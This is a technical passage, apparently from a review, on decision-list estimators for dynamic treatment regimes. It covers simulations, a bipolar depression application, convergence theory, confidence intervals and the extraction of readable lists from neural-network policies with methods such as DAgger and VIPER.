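| give everyone 1 | 1.333 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 1.453 | 1.33 |

The first row is best under the new criterion, and the last row is best under the old one. The cut-off is 0.05 rather than 0 because the search keeps adding patients until the loss on the next one reaches ζ. The next clause gives treatment 1 to patients with x above 0.95, and the default gives −1 to those in between. The finished list yields 1.415, almost the full 17/12 ≈ 1.417. With η at 0.04, however, the search would choose "everyone" in the first round and miss the better list, so the new criterion solves the problem only if the penalties are small.

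The search is still greedy, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it converges to a well-defined target as the data grow, under conditions discussed in the next section.

### Finding the cut-offs quickly

The 2015 method took its cut-offs from a fixed set, while the 2018 method tries every value in the data. For n patients, a clause with two variables therefore has about n² possible pairs of cut-offs. Evaluating each pair means adding up n predictions, so the total number of steps is of order n³. With 400 patients, that is 64 million steps for each pair of variables and each treatment.

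Sorting the patients removes most of this work. Each patient covered by a clause adds a score, which is the predicted loss under the clause's treatment minus ζ, and the best clause has the lowest total. Suppose four patients, from youngest to oldest, have scores of −1, −2, 4 and −1. The running totals are −1, −3, 1 and 0, so the best clause of the form "age at most …" covers the two youngest. One pass through the sorted patients tests every cut-off, because moving the cut-off past one more patient changes the total by only that patient's score.

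Two variables, such as age and blood pressure, have no common order. The algorithm sorts patients by age and adds them one at a time to a binary tree whose leaves are in order of blood pressure. Each node of the tree stores two numbers for the patients below it: the sum of their costs, and the lowest total that any blood pressure cut-off among them can achieve. That lowest total is the smaller of

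- the lowest total in the left branch, and
- the sum of the left branch plus the lowest total in the right branch.

Adding a patient changes only the nodes on the path from one leaf to the top, about log₂ n of them. The top node then holds the best result for the current age cut-off. Adding all n patients takes on the order of n log n steps, or roughly 3,500 for 400 patients. With d variables and m treatments, the time to find one clause grows as n log n × d² × m.

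This saving applies only to the search for lists. Standard methods for kernel ridge regression still solve a system with one equation per patient, which takes time of order n³. With large data sets, the teacher may therefore take longer to fit than the lists.

### Five simulated scenarios

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 100, 200 or 400 patients. They generated 1,000 data sets of each size and evaluated each regime on 100,000 new patients. They took four of the five scenarios from earlier work on outcome weighted learning, which treats the choice of treatment as a classification problem, and adapted the fifth from Murphy's 2003 paper.

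- Scenario I has two stages and 50 variables. The best second treatment depends on a ring-shaped region formed by two of the variables.
- Scenario II also has two stages, and linear regressions describe the Q-functions well.
- Scenario III has three stages. The best policy compares one measurement with a cut-off at each stage, and each wrong choice reduces an ideal outcome of 20.
- Scenario IV adds 47 irrelevant variables to scenario III.
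- Scenario V has ten stages, with seven treatments to choose from at each.

The comparison methods were Q-learning with a penalised linear regression, Q-learning with a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and two versions of outcome weighted learning, BOWL and SOWL. BOWL works backwards through the stages, while SOWL handles them all at once. Neither BOWL nor SOWL can choose among more than two treatments. The average values were as follows.

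| Scenario | Patients | List | Linear regression | Random forest | BOWL | SOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 6.63 | 6.55 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| I | 400 | 6.94 | 6.66 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| II | 100 | 3.66 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.15 | 2.77 |
| II | 400 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.71 | 3.37 | 2.91 |
| III | 100 | 14.49 | 5.42 | 12.94 | 10.65 | 10.27 |
| III | 400 | 18.60 | 8.41 | 18.02 | 15.33 | 16.22 |
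| IV | 100 | 13.38 | 4.54 | 11.47 | 6.72 | 6.04 |
| IV | 400 | 18.84 | 8.61 | 17.04 | 10.75 | 9.38 |
| V | 100 | 23.68 | 12.97 | 17.83 | – | – |
| V | 400 | 26.80 | 16.65 | 24.73 | – | – |

In scenario I, giving every patient the same second treatment yields a value of 6.70, and most of the other methods did no better. The simulation's formulas imply that the best possible regime would average about 7.25. With 400 patients, the list therefore achieves a little under half of the possible benefit from tailoring, and with 100 patients it does slightly worse than no tailoring.

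Scenarios III and IV suit lists particularly well because the best policy at each stage is a two-clause list. Irrelevant variables hurt outcome weighted learning badly but barely affected the list, which did slightly better in scenario IV than in scenario III with 400 patients. The paper does not explain this. The averages also do not show how unreliable a small trial can be. With 100 patients in scenario III, the value of the list had a standard deviation of 2.8 across data sets.

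In the 2015 simulations, the hardest case for lists was a best choice that depended equally on four variables. None of the five scenarios includes such a case. In scenario II, the second treatment depends on a weighted sum, but the first-stage outcome dominates that sum, so a single cut-off on the outcome can closely approximate a rule based on the full sum.

The table also cannot show how much the list loses by being interpretable, because it has no column for the list's teacher. The random forest is a different flexible method, so a difference between its result and the list's could come from the regression, the list format or both. When the list wins in scenario V, Zhang and colleagues suggest that kernel regression may have helped and that simpler regimes may generalise better to new patients. If the second explanation is right, the list might even beat its teacher, making the return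 gap negative. Neither the paper's supplement nor Zhang's thesis compares the list with its teacher.

The comparison would not be difficult to add. Analysts would repeat the backward steps with the same kernel regression, but carry back the value of π^Q at every stage without fitting any lists. They would then evaluate this policy on the same 100,000 patients. The second pass is necessary because the original Q-functions assume that lists choose all later treatments.

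### Two lists for bipolar depression

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to part of STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder. All patients took a mood stabiliser. At the start, the investigators randomly assigned a quarter to add the antidepressant bupropion, a quarter to add paroxetine and half to add a placebo. After six weeks, patients who had responded continued as before. Patients who had not responded to an antidepressant could take a higher dose. The investigators randomly assigned those who had not responded to the placebo to one of the two antidepressants.

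The original investigators had found little benefit from adding antidepressants on average, so it was natural to ask whether some patients benefit. Wu, Laber and colleagues (2015) had already analysed this part of the study with Q-learning in *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* The 2018 method produced one list for each stage, using a depression score (SUM-D) and a mood elevation score (SUM-ME), both lower in healthier patients.

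At the start of treatment:

1. If SUM-D is above 8.625, add bupropion.
2. Otherwise, if SUM-D is at most 4.875 and the patient is not white, add paroxetine.
3. Otherwise, add a placebo.

At week 6:

1. If SUM-ME is at most 0.875, give bupropion.
2. Otherwise, if SUM-D is above 8.5, give bupropion.
3. Otherwise, give paroxetine.

A white patient with a SUM-D of 7 would start on a mood stabiliser and a placebo, which in ordinary care means a mood stabiliser alone. If the patient had not responded by week 6 and had scores of 1.5 for mood elevation and 9 for depression at that point, the patient would receive bupropion under the second clause.

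The first two clauses at week 6 prescribe the same drug, so together they mean "if mood elevation is low or depression is high, give bupropion". The 2018 method leaves out the "or" that the 2015 method allowed within a clause, because two consecutive clauses can express the same condition and, as with the breast cancer rule, may make a measurement unnecessary.

In the trial, only patients who had not responded to the placebo had a choice to make at week 6, but the week 6 list does not include this restriction. A patient doing well on paroxetine with a SUM-ME of 0.5 meets the first clause, so a doctor who had only the list might switch that patient to bupropion, although under the trial's rules the patient would continue with paroxetine. An expert therefore needs to know which patients a list is for, as well as what its clauses prescribe.

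The paper offers little evidence that these lists would help patients. Zhang and colleagues say that tailoring antidepressants to the initial depression score may improve the average outcome, but they do not estimate the value of the regime or compare it with a mood stabiliser alone. They also included only patients with complete data for the start and first stage. Where the final depression score was missing, they used the patient's last recorded score, which assumes that the scores of people who left the study did not change afterwards.

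It is also unclear how the analysts coded the outcome. A low SUM-D is good, but the estimator treats higher outcomes as better, so the analysts had to reverse the sign before fitting the lists. They may have done this even though the paper doesn't mention it, but a tutorial in Zhang's thesis appears to leave the step out. The tutorial uses simulated data on meal replacement for adolescents with obesity, and its code enters body mass index at 12 months as the outcome without reversing the sign. Taken literally, the resulting lists recommend whichever diet leads to a higher body mass index. A reader could not detect this from the clauses without already knowing which diet works better for whom.

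### Software and later estimators

Zhang has released the estimator as an R package, *listdtr* (Zhang, 2021). By default it builds lists of up to ten clauses and uses five-fold cross-validation. Its *build.rule* function fits a list to any table that gives the loss for each patient under each treatment (RDocumentation). A user could calculate these losses from a neural network's Q-function instead of a kernel regression, and so use the function to extract a list from a neural policy.

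Other statisticians also use readable rules, but in the form of trees or simple thresholds. Wang and Tom name the causal tree as one of the standard ways of estimating a regime.

Recent estimators mostly address problems with the data. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) is designed for survival times, which are often incomplete because a study ends while some patients are still alive. Like the 2018 method, it works backwards from the last stage, assuming at each stage that later treatment will follow the best available rules. Because few patients match a regime at every stage, *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) also uses patients who match it only part of the way. Its regimes consist of rules such as "treat if the measurement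 is at most ψ", which analysts can combine with "and" or "or".

*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL) to Estimate the Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime* (October 2026) estimates each patient's preferences from data and uses them when fitting a tree for each stage. In tests on simulated patients with three treatments at each of two stages, the method chose the right treatment at both stages more than 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choice. It did roughly 10% better when the best policy was itself a tree.

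Random choice is a weak baseline, and the proportion of correct choices does not measure how much reward the mistakes lose. The investigators therefore also compared each patient's predicted reward under the recommended treatments with the reward under the treatments actually received. On average across four scenarios, more than 85% of patients did better with the recommendations. This does not compare the trees with a more flexible policy fitted to the same data, so, like the 2018 simulations, it does not measure how much performance is lost by keeping the policy readable.

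## Consistency, convergence rates and confidence intervals

If a trial had enrolled 400 different patients, the estimated list would probably have been different. An estimator is consistent if its lists approach a single target as the data grow, and its convergence rate is how fast they do so. Zhang and colleagues proved consistency for their 2018 method and bounded its convergence rate. To their knowledge, these were the first convergence rates for decision lists. The bounds are weak for lists of more than one or two clauses, and the target is not always the best list.

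### Why cut-offs are hard to estimate

A small change in a linear regression coefficient changes every prediction slightly, but moving a list's cut-off from age 60 to 61 switches the treatment of patients between those ages and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The estimated value of a list is therefore a step function of each cut-off, flat between one patient's age and the next. Its slope is zero wherever it exists, so gradient methods cannot find the best cut-off. The usual proof that an estimate has a roughly normal error also fails, because it depends on the criterion being smooth near its peak.

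An invented trial with patients' ages spread evenly from 40 to 90 illustrates the effect on accuracy. Surgery is 2 points better than a drug at age 40, and its advantage falls steadily to −2 points at age 90. The best rule is therefore "if age is at most 65, operate; otherwise, give the drug". The trial assigns each treatment to half of its n patients, and outcomes vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. Let δ be the share of all patients whose ages lie between 65 and a wrong cut-off, so that a δ of 0.1 means the cut-off is wrong by five years.

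The wrong cut-off lowers the true value by 2δ². Patients very close to 65 lose almost nothing, and the average loss among the patients in the strip is 2δ.

The estimate of this loss is noisy. Both rules treat everyone outside the strip identically, so the comparison depends only on the roughly nδ patients inside the strip. Each contributes an error with a standard deviation of 2, because the value formula divides by the treatment probability of 0.5. Averaging over all n patients in the trial gives the estimate a standard error of 2√(δ/n).

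The data can rule out the wrong cut-off only when the loss is larger than the noise. The two are equal when

2δ² = 2√(δ/n), which gives δ = n^(−1/3).

With 1,000 patients, the typical error is about 0.1, or five years, and halving it takes 8,000 patients. In a smooth problem, the noise would shrink in proportion to δ instead of √δ. The error would then fall as n^(−1/2), and four times the data would halve it. (A neural network's recorded actions contain no outcome noise, so this calculation does not apply directly to lists extracted from one.)

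*Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) proves a general theorem for problems of this type. The theorem covers several older estimators, such as the maximum score estimator in econometrics, which also counts cases on either side of a boundary. In the limit, the error has the same distribution as the location of a random curve's highest point, which is not normal.

The rule's value is much less sensitive than its cut-off. In the invented trial, an error of five years in the cut-off lowers the value by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 points, while the best rule gains 0.5 points over giving everyone the same treatment. An analyst could therefore report a list whose value is close to the best possible, even though its cut-off of 61 has no special meaning.

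The cube-root rate also depends on how gradually the benefit changes. If surgery were 2 points better for everyone up to 65 and 2 points worse for everyone older, the loss would be 2δ instead of 2δ², and the balance would give an error of only 1/n. Zhang's thesis simulates this type of jump for the 2015 estimator. In setting I, the second treatment's effect drops from +2 to −1 at the boundary. With 10,000 patients, the list differed from the best policy for 0.18% of new patients, and with a million, for 0.02%. The error in the cut-offs fell roughly as n^(−1/2), faster than the cube-root rate but slower than 1/n. The 2015 search only considers a finite set of cut-offs, which may explain the difference.

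### What the 2018 theorems assume

The 2018 method has a further source of error, because it searches for a list using Q-functions that a kernel regression has estimated. Its two theorems rest on four assumptions:

1. All variables and outcomes lie within fixed limits.
2. Every treatment has at least some minimum probability at each stage, whatever the patient's history.
3. The true Q-functions are smooth to degree r. Having r continuous derivatives is enough. With r = 1, a function can have a kink, as |x| does at zero, but it cannot jump.
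4. At each step of the search, a single clause is clearly the best. If a clause covers a slightly different group of patients, differing by a share δ of the population, the criterion must fall by at least κδ² for some constant κ > 0. Clauses that differ by more than a small share, or prescribe another treatment, must be worse by a fixed amount.

In the fourth assumption, the distance between two clauses is the probability that a patient meets one condition but not the other. "Sex is at most 0" and "sex is at most 0.5" therefore count as the same condition if sex is coded as 0 or 1.

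With several stages, the third assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. Zhang and colleagues chose this form of smoothness because taking the best of several treatments creates kinks. But the method carries back the value of a list, which can jump. Suppose the second-stage list gives one drug to patients whose age at enrolment was at most 50 and another drug to the rest. If the two drugs differ in value for some 50-year-olds, the expected later outcome jumps at age 50. Age is also a first-stage variable, so the first-stage Q-function jumps there and violates the assumption.

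Several of the paper's simulations break the assumptions. In scenario III, patients whose third measurement is just below 40 lose 16 points if they receive the treatment that is ideal just above 40, so the Q-function jumps. It also jumps in scenarios IV and V. In scenario I, the effect of the second treatment depends on x₁² + x₂², and both variables are distributed symmetrically around zero. Any clause that is the first to use x₁, such as "x₁ > 1", therefore has a mirror image, "x₁ ≤ −1", that is equally good but covers different patients. The fourth assumption then fails because no single clause is the best.

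The assumptions are enough for the proof, but the method can perform well without them. When two clauses tie, the estimated list can keep switching between two lists while its value still converges.

### The rate for continuous variables

Theorem 1 bounds the probability that the estimated list π̂ and its target π\* prescribe different treatments for a new patient. For a single stage, the preprint states it as

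P{π̂(X) ≠ π\*(X)} ≤ c·n^(−φ+ξ), where φ = (2/3)^L × 2r/(2r + d).

L is the number of clauses in the target, including the default, and d is the number of variables. The constant c does not depend on n, and ξ can be any positive number. The theorem also bounds the loss in value at the same rate, apart from a term of order n^(−1/2).

The fraction 2r/(2r + d) comes from the kernel regression. As the number of variables grows, each patient has fewer close neighbours in the data, so estimating an arbitrary smooth function takes more patients. With r = 2 and d = 4, the fraction is 0.5.

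The factor of 2/3 comes from the same balance as the cube-root rate. Suppose the regression's typical error is e. When the search compares two regions that differ by a share δ of patients, only the errors for those patients matter, and they can shift the comparison by up to about √δ × e. The criterion falls by a multiple of δ², so the balance is

δ² = √δ × e, which gives δ = e^(2/3).

If e were n^(−1/2), as in a simple regression with the right formula, this would again be the cube-root rate.

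But the supplement's proof gives the exponent φ = (2/3)^L × r/(2r + d), half the one printed in the theorem. The rate n^(−2r/(2r+d)) applies to the regression's mean squared error, but the balance depends on the typical error. The proof therefore uses the square root of that rate, n^(−r/(2r+d)). Zhang's thesis also gives the smaller exponent. For r = 2 and d = 4, and ignoring ξ, the two exponents have the following consequences.

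| Clauses, including the default | Printed exponent | Data needed to halve the bound | Exponent in the proof | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 8 times | 0.167 | 64 times |
| 2 | 0.222 | 23 times | 0.111 | 512 times |
| 3 | 0.148 | 108 times | 0.074 | about 11,600 times |

Earlier stages have even smaller exponents, because their outcomes include values predicted from later lists. The theorem replaces 2r/(2r + d) with the next stage's φ whenever φ is smaller. With two stages of three clauses each, as in the lists for bipolar depression, the printed exponent for the first stage is 0.044. At that rate, halving the bound would take about 7 million times as much data.

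These figures are upper bounds, and there are good reasons to expect lists to do better. The formula includes a factor of 2/3 even for a list of length one, which has only a default clause and so no cut-off to estimate. The search criterion also gives the default, "everyone left", a bonus for using no variables, and any similar clause with a cut-off loses part of that bonus. If the bonus stays fixed as the data grow, the search should identify the default much faster than the formula implies.

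The formula also compounds the errors of successive clauses. If the first clause misplaces a share e₁ of patients, the second clause is fitted to a slightly wrong group. A lemma in the supplement bounds the effect on the next comparison by a multiple of √δ × √e₁, but the proof appears to use √δ × e₁, which is smaller. Keeping the lemma's square root would multiply the exponent by 1/3 instead of 2/3 for each clause after the first, weakening the guarantee further.

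The lemma is probably too pessimistic in practice, because it allows the patients misplaced by the first clause to be the same ones who lie near the second clause's cut-off. Suppose the first clause tests age and the second tests blood pressure, and the two are unrelated. Then only a share of about δ × e₁ of patients falls in both groups. The balance becomes δ² = δ × e₁, or δ = e₁, so the first clause's error carries over to the second without growing.

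The simulations also suggest faster convergence. In scenario III the ideal outcome is 20, and the lists fell short of it by 5.5 points with 100 patients, 2.6 with 200 and 1.4 with 400. Each doubling of the data roughly halved the loss. For a two-clause list, halving the printed bound would take at least 4.8 times the data, even at the last stage and with a perfectly smooth Q-function. The jumps in scenario III probably help, because they make a wrong cut-off lower the outcome more, which makes the error easier to detect.

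Irrelevant variables make the bound shrink much more slowly as the data grow. If 4 of 50 variables matter and the regression treats all 50 alike, the printed exponent for a one-clause list falls from 0.333 to 0.049, and halving the bound takes over a million times the data. In Theorem 1, d can be the number of relevant variables if the kernel's weights on the others stay bounded while the weights on the relevant ones grow with the data. Analysts do not know in advance which variables are relevant, so they set the weights by cross-validation, and the theorem does not prove that this achieves the faster rate.

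### The rate for discrete variables

Theorem 2 covers variables with a finite number of possible values, such as sex or a yes-or-no symptom. The probability of disagreement is then at most c₁e^(−c₂n), so it falls exponentially in n, and errors no longer build up from one clause to the next.

A clause can divide the patients in only finitely many ways, so the best clause beats the second best by a fixed amount. If this gap is 0.1 and the patient-by-patient difference between the two clauses has a standard deviation of 1, the worse clause looks better in 16% of trials with 100 patients, 2.3% of trials with 400 and 0.003% of trials with 1,600.

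If the gap were 0.01, reaching these probabilities would require 100 times as many patients. All recorded measurements are discrete, since clinics record age in years and blood pressure in whole units. But when a variable has many possible values, adjacent cut-offs assign almost everyone the same treatment, so the gaps are tiny and the exponential decline begins only with very large samples. Eight of the eleven first-stage variables in the bipolar study are categories, such as sex and work status, but four of the five comparisons in the two estimated lists use depression or mood scores, which take many more values.

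### Which list the estimator approaches

The target π\* is the list that the 2018 search would build from the true Q-functions and the whole population. It therefore depends on the coverage bonus ζ and the simplicity bonus η. In the previous section's example, where the best first cut-off was 0, the search chose 0.05 because ζ rewarded covering more patients. No amount of data would correct this if ζ stayed the same. Analysts usually choose ζ and η by cross-validation, so two data sets from the same population can lead to different targets.

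Zhang and colleagues state that their method, unlike many greedy algorithms, is consistent for the global maximum, meaning the best list in the permitted class. Their theorems do not prove this, because they define π\* by the greedy steps. A limit on length is enough to make the claim fail, as can happen when a test divides patients into three groups but the list can have only two clauses, including the default.

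| Test score | Share of patients | Better treatment | Loss per patient from the other treatment | Average loss over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 50% | A | 2 | 1 |
| middle | 10% | B | 40 | 4 |
| high | 40% | A | 5 | 2 |

The best two-clause list is "if the score is high, give A; otherwise, give B". It gives the wrong treatment only to the low group, for an average loss of 1. The greedy search instead starts by giving A to the low group. Giving A to either the low or the high group adds no loss as long as the flexible rule π^Q treats the rest, and the low group is larger. The search must then give everyone else the same treatment. It assigns B, which is wrong for the high group, so the finished list has an average loss of 2.

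Changing the bonuses does not help in this example. If ζ is below about 6, the first clause gives A to the low group. If ζ is higher, the search gives B to everyone and loses 3. The only other way to write the best list is to start with "if the score is low or middle, give B", but one of the two choices above always scores higher. The example has discrete variables and no ties, so the estimates converge exponentially fast to a list that is not the best.

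With three clauses, the search would find the ideal policy by giving A to the low group, A to the high group and B to the rest. More generally, suppose that variables are discrete, some list achieves the best possible policy, and length is unlimited. At any point, the search can add the first clause of that ideal list that still applies to someone left over. It can do so without loss, because none of the remaining patients meet an earlier condition in the ideal list. If the bonuses are small enough, the search therefore never has to accept a loss. Zhang and colleagues' statement holds in this case, but the list may be longer than the ideal one, and a strict length limit is what makes a list easy to read. With several stages, working backwards can also miss the best combination of lists, as the previous section explained.

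The 2015 search is also greedy, and no theorem shows that it finds the best list. Zhang's thesis tests it with large samples in the two simulated settings where the best policy is a list. With continuous outcomes, the loss shrank towards zero in both. With yes-or-no outcomes in setting V, the list had the right form and variables in 79% of data sets with 10,000 patients and 97% of those with a million. But the list still differed from the best policy for 4.5% of patients when the data set had 100,000 patients, and for 4.4% when it had a million. Because the tenfold increase in data made almost no difference, the lists may have been settling on a policy slightly worse than the best, though Zhang suggests that yes-or-no outcomes may need even larger samples.

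### Margins of error for a list's value

An analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the value of a list chosen in advance in the usual way, because the estimated value is an average of patients' scores. If the analyst used the same data to choose the list, the interval has to account for that choice. This is difficult when some patients do equally well under either treatment.

The problem arises even with one group of patients and two treatments, A and B. Let θ be the true advantage of B over A. The best policy gives B if θ is positive and A otherwise, so it gains max(θ, 0) over giving everyone A. Suppose a trial estimates θ with a standard error of 0.1.

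If θ is 1, the estimate is almost certainly positive, and the estimated gain has the usual normal error. If θ is 0, the estimated gain is zero in half of trials and positive in the rest, so on average it is 0.04 too high. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve both this bias and the standard error, so the bias never becomes negligible compared with the margin of error.

Statisticians call this problem non-regular. When θ is near zero, changes in it that are too small for the trial to detect alter the shape of the error distribution. According to *Dynamic treatment regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2010), no regular or asymptotically unbiased estimator exists here, so a better formula cannot remove the problem. With more variables, the problem arises whenever the choice of treatment makes no difference for some positive share of patients. In a regime with several stages, the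 value carried back from the last stage has the same kink at zero, which also affects estimates for earlier stages.

The fourth assumption of the 2018 theorems excludes an extreme version of this case, in which two treatments are equally good for everyone. "Give everyone A" and "give everyone B" then tie, and no clause is clearly the best. The bipolar study may come close to this extreme, since the average benefit from antidepressants was small.

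#### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap draws many samples of n patients from the original data, with replacement, and uses the variation in the results to estimate the error. Suppose θ is 0 but the trial estimates it as 0.1, one standard error too high. The bootstrap estimates then centre on 0.1, and only 16% of them fall below zero, whereas half the estimates from repeated trials would. More data do not solve this, because the estimate and its standard error shrink together, so the estimate typically remains about one standard error from zero.

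One remedy, the m-out-of-n bootstrap, draws resamples of m patients from a trial of n, with m smaller than n. If the trial has 10,000 patients and each resample has 400, the standard error in the resamples is five times the original. An estimate one original standard error above zero is then only 0.2 resample standard errors above zero, so 42% of the resampled estimates fall below zero, which is much closer to the correct half. The analyst then rescales the results to the full sample size. Choosing m is difficult because too large a value brings back the original problem and too small a value makes the interval unreliable.

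Laber and colleagues propose an adaptive confidence interval and illustrate it with a study of children with ADHD. The method tests whether each patient's treatment effect can be distinguished from zero. For patients whose effect cannot, it allows for a range of possible small effects, which widens the interval. For the rest, it works like an ordinary bootstrap.

The ordinary bootstrap also fails for cut-offs that converge at the cube-root rate. It treats the original sample as the population, but the criterion is a step function in the sample, while in the population it falls smoothly on either side of the best cut-off. Replacing the step function with a smooth curve of the right shape makes the bootstrap valid again.

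#### Separating the search from the evaluation

Sample splitting avoids most of these difficulties. The analyst estimates a list from one half of the patients and calculates its value from the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the list, the ordinary interval is valid however the search worked. But the list is based on half as much data, and the interval is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all the patients. The interval also applies only to the value of that list, and the best policy could have a higher value.

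Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) developed an estimator of the best policy's value that uses most of the patients for evaluation. After an initial batch, it takes the patients one at a time. It estimates a policy from the patients so far, scores the next patient under that policy, adds that patient to the data and repeats. It then averages the scores, giving less weight to the noisier ones. Each patient is scored under a policy estimated without their data, so the search for the best policy cannot inflate the scores.

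Their interval is valid even if some patients do equally well under either treatment, as long as the values of the estimated policies approach the best possible value quickly enough. Short lists may not meet this condition. If they converge to a policy worse than the best one, the interval applies to the value of the lists and misses the value of the best policy.

The bias correction for the 2015 estimator uses every patient both to choose the list and to estimate its value. It repeats the search on reweighted data, then subtracts the average amount by which each new list's estimated value in the reweighted data exceeds its value in the original data. Zhang's thesis centres an interval of the usual width on the corrected estimate. In the 2015 simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the list's true value at the following rates.

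| Outcome | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 86–95% of data sets | 94–95% |
| Yes or no | 33–97% of data sets | 96–100% |

The correction matters, especially for yes-or-no outcomes with 50 variables, where the uncorrected interval did worst. However, Zhang treats the list as fixed when calculating the interval's width and says that fully accounting for non-regularity is beyond the scope of the work. The simulations do not resolve this either. In settings I and IV, for example, almost every patient does better on one treatment than the other, so the results do not show how the interval performs when a large group would do equally well on either.

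### How much the list changes between samples

A confidence interval for a list's value does not measure how stable its clauses are. Two lists can have almost the same value but use different variables, and an expert reviewing one would want to know about the other.

Suppose two anxiety scales measure nearly the same thing, and a clause based on the first scale is only slightly better. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1, the worse of two clauses looked better in 16% of trials with 100 patients. If the search picks the second scale, slightly different patients are left for the later clauses, so those clauses may change too. The finished lists could look quite different even if they prescribe the same treatments for most patients.

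Comparing lists word by word exaggerates their instability, partly because different lists can express the same policy. The share of patients who receive the same treatment under both lists is a fairer measure of how much the policy has changed. But an expert judges the written conditions, so counting how often each variable appears is also useful.

The 2015 simulations provide some evidence on whether the lists include the right variables. With continuous outcomes, the lists almost always included every variable that affected the choice of treatment, except in the two settings where the best policy was based on weighted sums of several variables. In setting IV, where four variables matter equally, the lists included 93% of them on average. With yes-or-no outcomes, they included 79% when there were 10 candidate variables and 73% when there were 50, so a typical list with 50 candidates omitted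 about one of the four.

Lists can also include variables that do not matter. In setting V with yes-or-no outcomes, the average number of irrelevant variables per list rose from 1.6 with 10 candidate variables to about three with 50. Another sample would probably have led to different irrelevant variables in the list.

Fitted lists are likely to vary more on real data than in the simulations where the best policy is a list, because clinical variables often carry overlapping information and treatment effects are usually small. Zhang and colleagues repeated their fits to the breast cancer and depression data 100 times, but reported only average outcomes, not how often each variable appeared in the lists. Those frequencies would still understate the variation between separate trials, because any two fits shared most of their patients.

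Analysts can use the bootstrap to describe this variation even where it does not give a valid confidence interval. They could refit the list on a few hundred resamples and show the expert how often each variable appears, how far its cut-off moves and which patients' recommended treatment changes. If a clause disappears in half of the resamples but most patients keep the same recommendation, the expert should not read much into the choice of variable. If the recommendation changes for many patients, the data do not support a single policy for those patients.

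## Extracting a list from a neural policy

A clinical trial yields a fixed set of data. Researchers who want to summarise a neural network that controls a simulated machine can instead run it as often as they like and read off its action in any state. Most methods for extracting a list or a tree follow some version of these steps:

1. Run the teacher in its environment.
2. Record the states it reaches.
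3. Label each state with the teacher's action.
4. Weight the states, for instance by how much a mistake there would cost.
5. Grow clauses one at a time to match the labels of the states not yet covered.
6. Close the list with a default clause.
7. Run the list itself in the environment.
8. Correct it, usually by labelling the states it reached and returning to step 4.

### Labelling the states that the student reaches

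A list can match its teacher in almost every recorded state and still fail when it takes control. Suppose a network keeps a car in the middle of a straight road. All the recorded states lie close to the centre line, where the network's steering depends only on which way the car points. A list fitted to these states might read "if the car points left, steer right; otherwise, if it points right, steer left; otherwise, hold the wheel straight". When the list drives, small mistakes gradually move the car sideways until it is travelling along the verge, parallel to the road. The list then holds the wheel straight. The network would have steered back, but the data contain no example of this because the network never drove near the verge.

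The number of bad steps can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose the list makes a mistake in 0.1% of the states the teacher visits, a run lasts 100 steps, and after one mistake every later step goes wrong too. About one run in ten then contains a mistake, which spoils 50 steps on average. That makes about 5 bad steps per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this problem with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In the first round, the teacher is in control and the algorithm fits a student to the teacher's actions. In each later round, the student takes control, the teacher labels every state the student reaches, and the algorithm fits a new student to the labels from all rounds so far. Finally,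 it keeps the student that performs best in validation. In the car example, the second round would include states on the verge, labelled "steer back". The new list might begin with "if the car is more than a metre right of centre, steer left".

Ross and colleagues prove that if some student can fit the pooled data well, then after enough rounds at least one of the students makes few mistakes in the states it reaches itself. Their proof requires a convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the global one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that decision trees do not meet this condition. Decision lists don't either, because changing their cut-offs or clause order changes the policy in jumps, so DAgger is a heuristic for both.

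The extra states can also make a list a worse description of the network. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that the teacher would never encounter some of these states, yet they affect the student's structure. A list that will drive the car needs the clause about the verge, but if the list only has to describe a network that will keep driving, that clause takes up space that could describe something the network actually does.

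### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, called VIPER, adds weights to DAgger. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s and the minimum is over all actions. It measures how much the worst action would lose if the teacher took over again afterwards. For a program that balances a pole on a cart, Q might be 100 for one push and 99 for the other when the pole is upright, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 90 and 5, which gives a weight of 85.

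In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the pooled states with probabilities proportional to these weights. The second state is therefore 85 times as likely as the first to be picked in each draw. A standard tree-learning program then fits the student without modification, and a list learner could use the same training set. On the video game Pong, the weights made the trees about a tenth the size of plain DAgger's at the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which optimises trees directly, argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

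VIPER gives all mistakes in a state the same weight because the weight depends on the worst action. If braking is worth 10, coasting 9.9 and accelerating 2, the weight is 8 whether the student coasts or accelerates. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, penalizes each mistake by the advantage it loses, which is 0.1 for coasting and 8 for accelerating.

For teachers that have no Q-function, only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. A state where the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 gets a weight of 6.9, and one where it gives them 0.6 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.4. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may have little to do with how much a mistake would lower the total reward.

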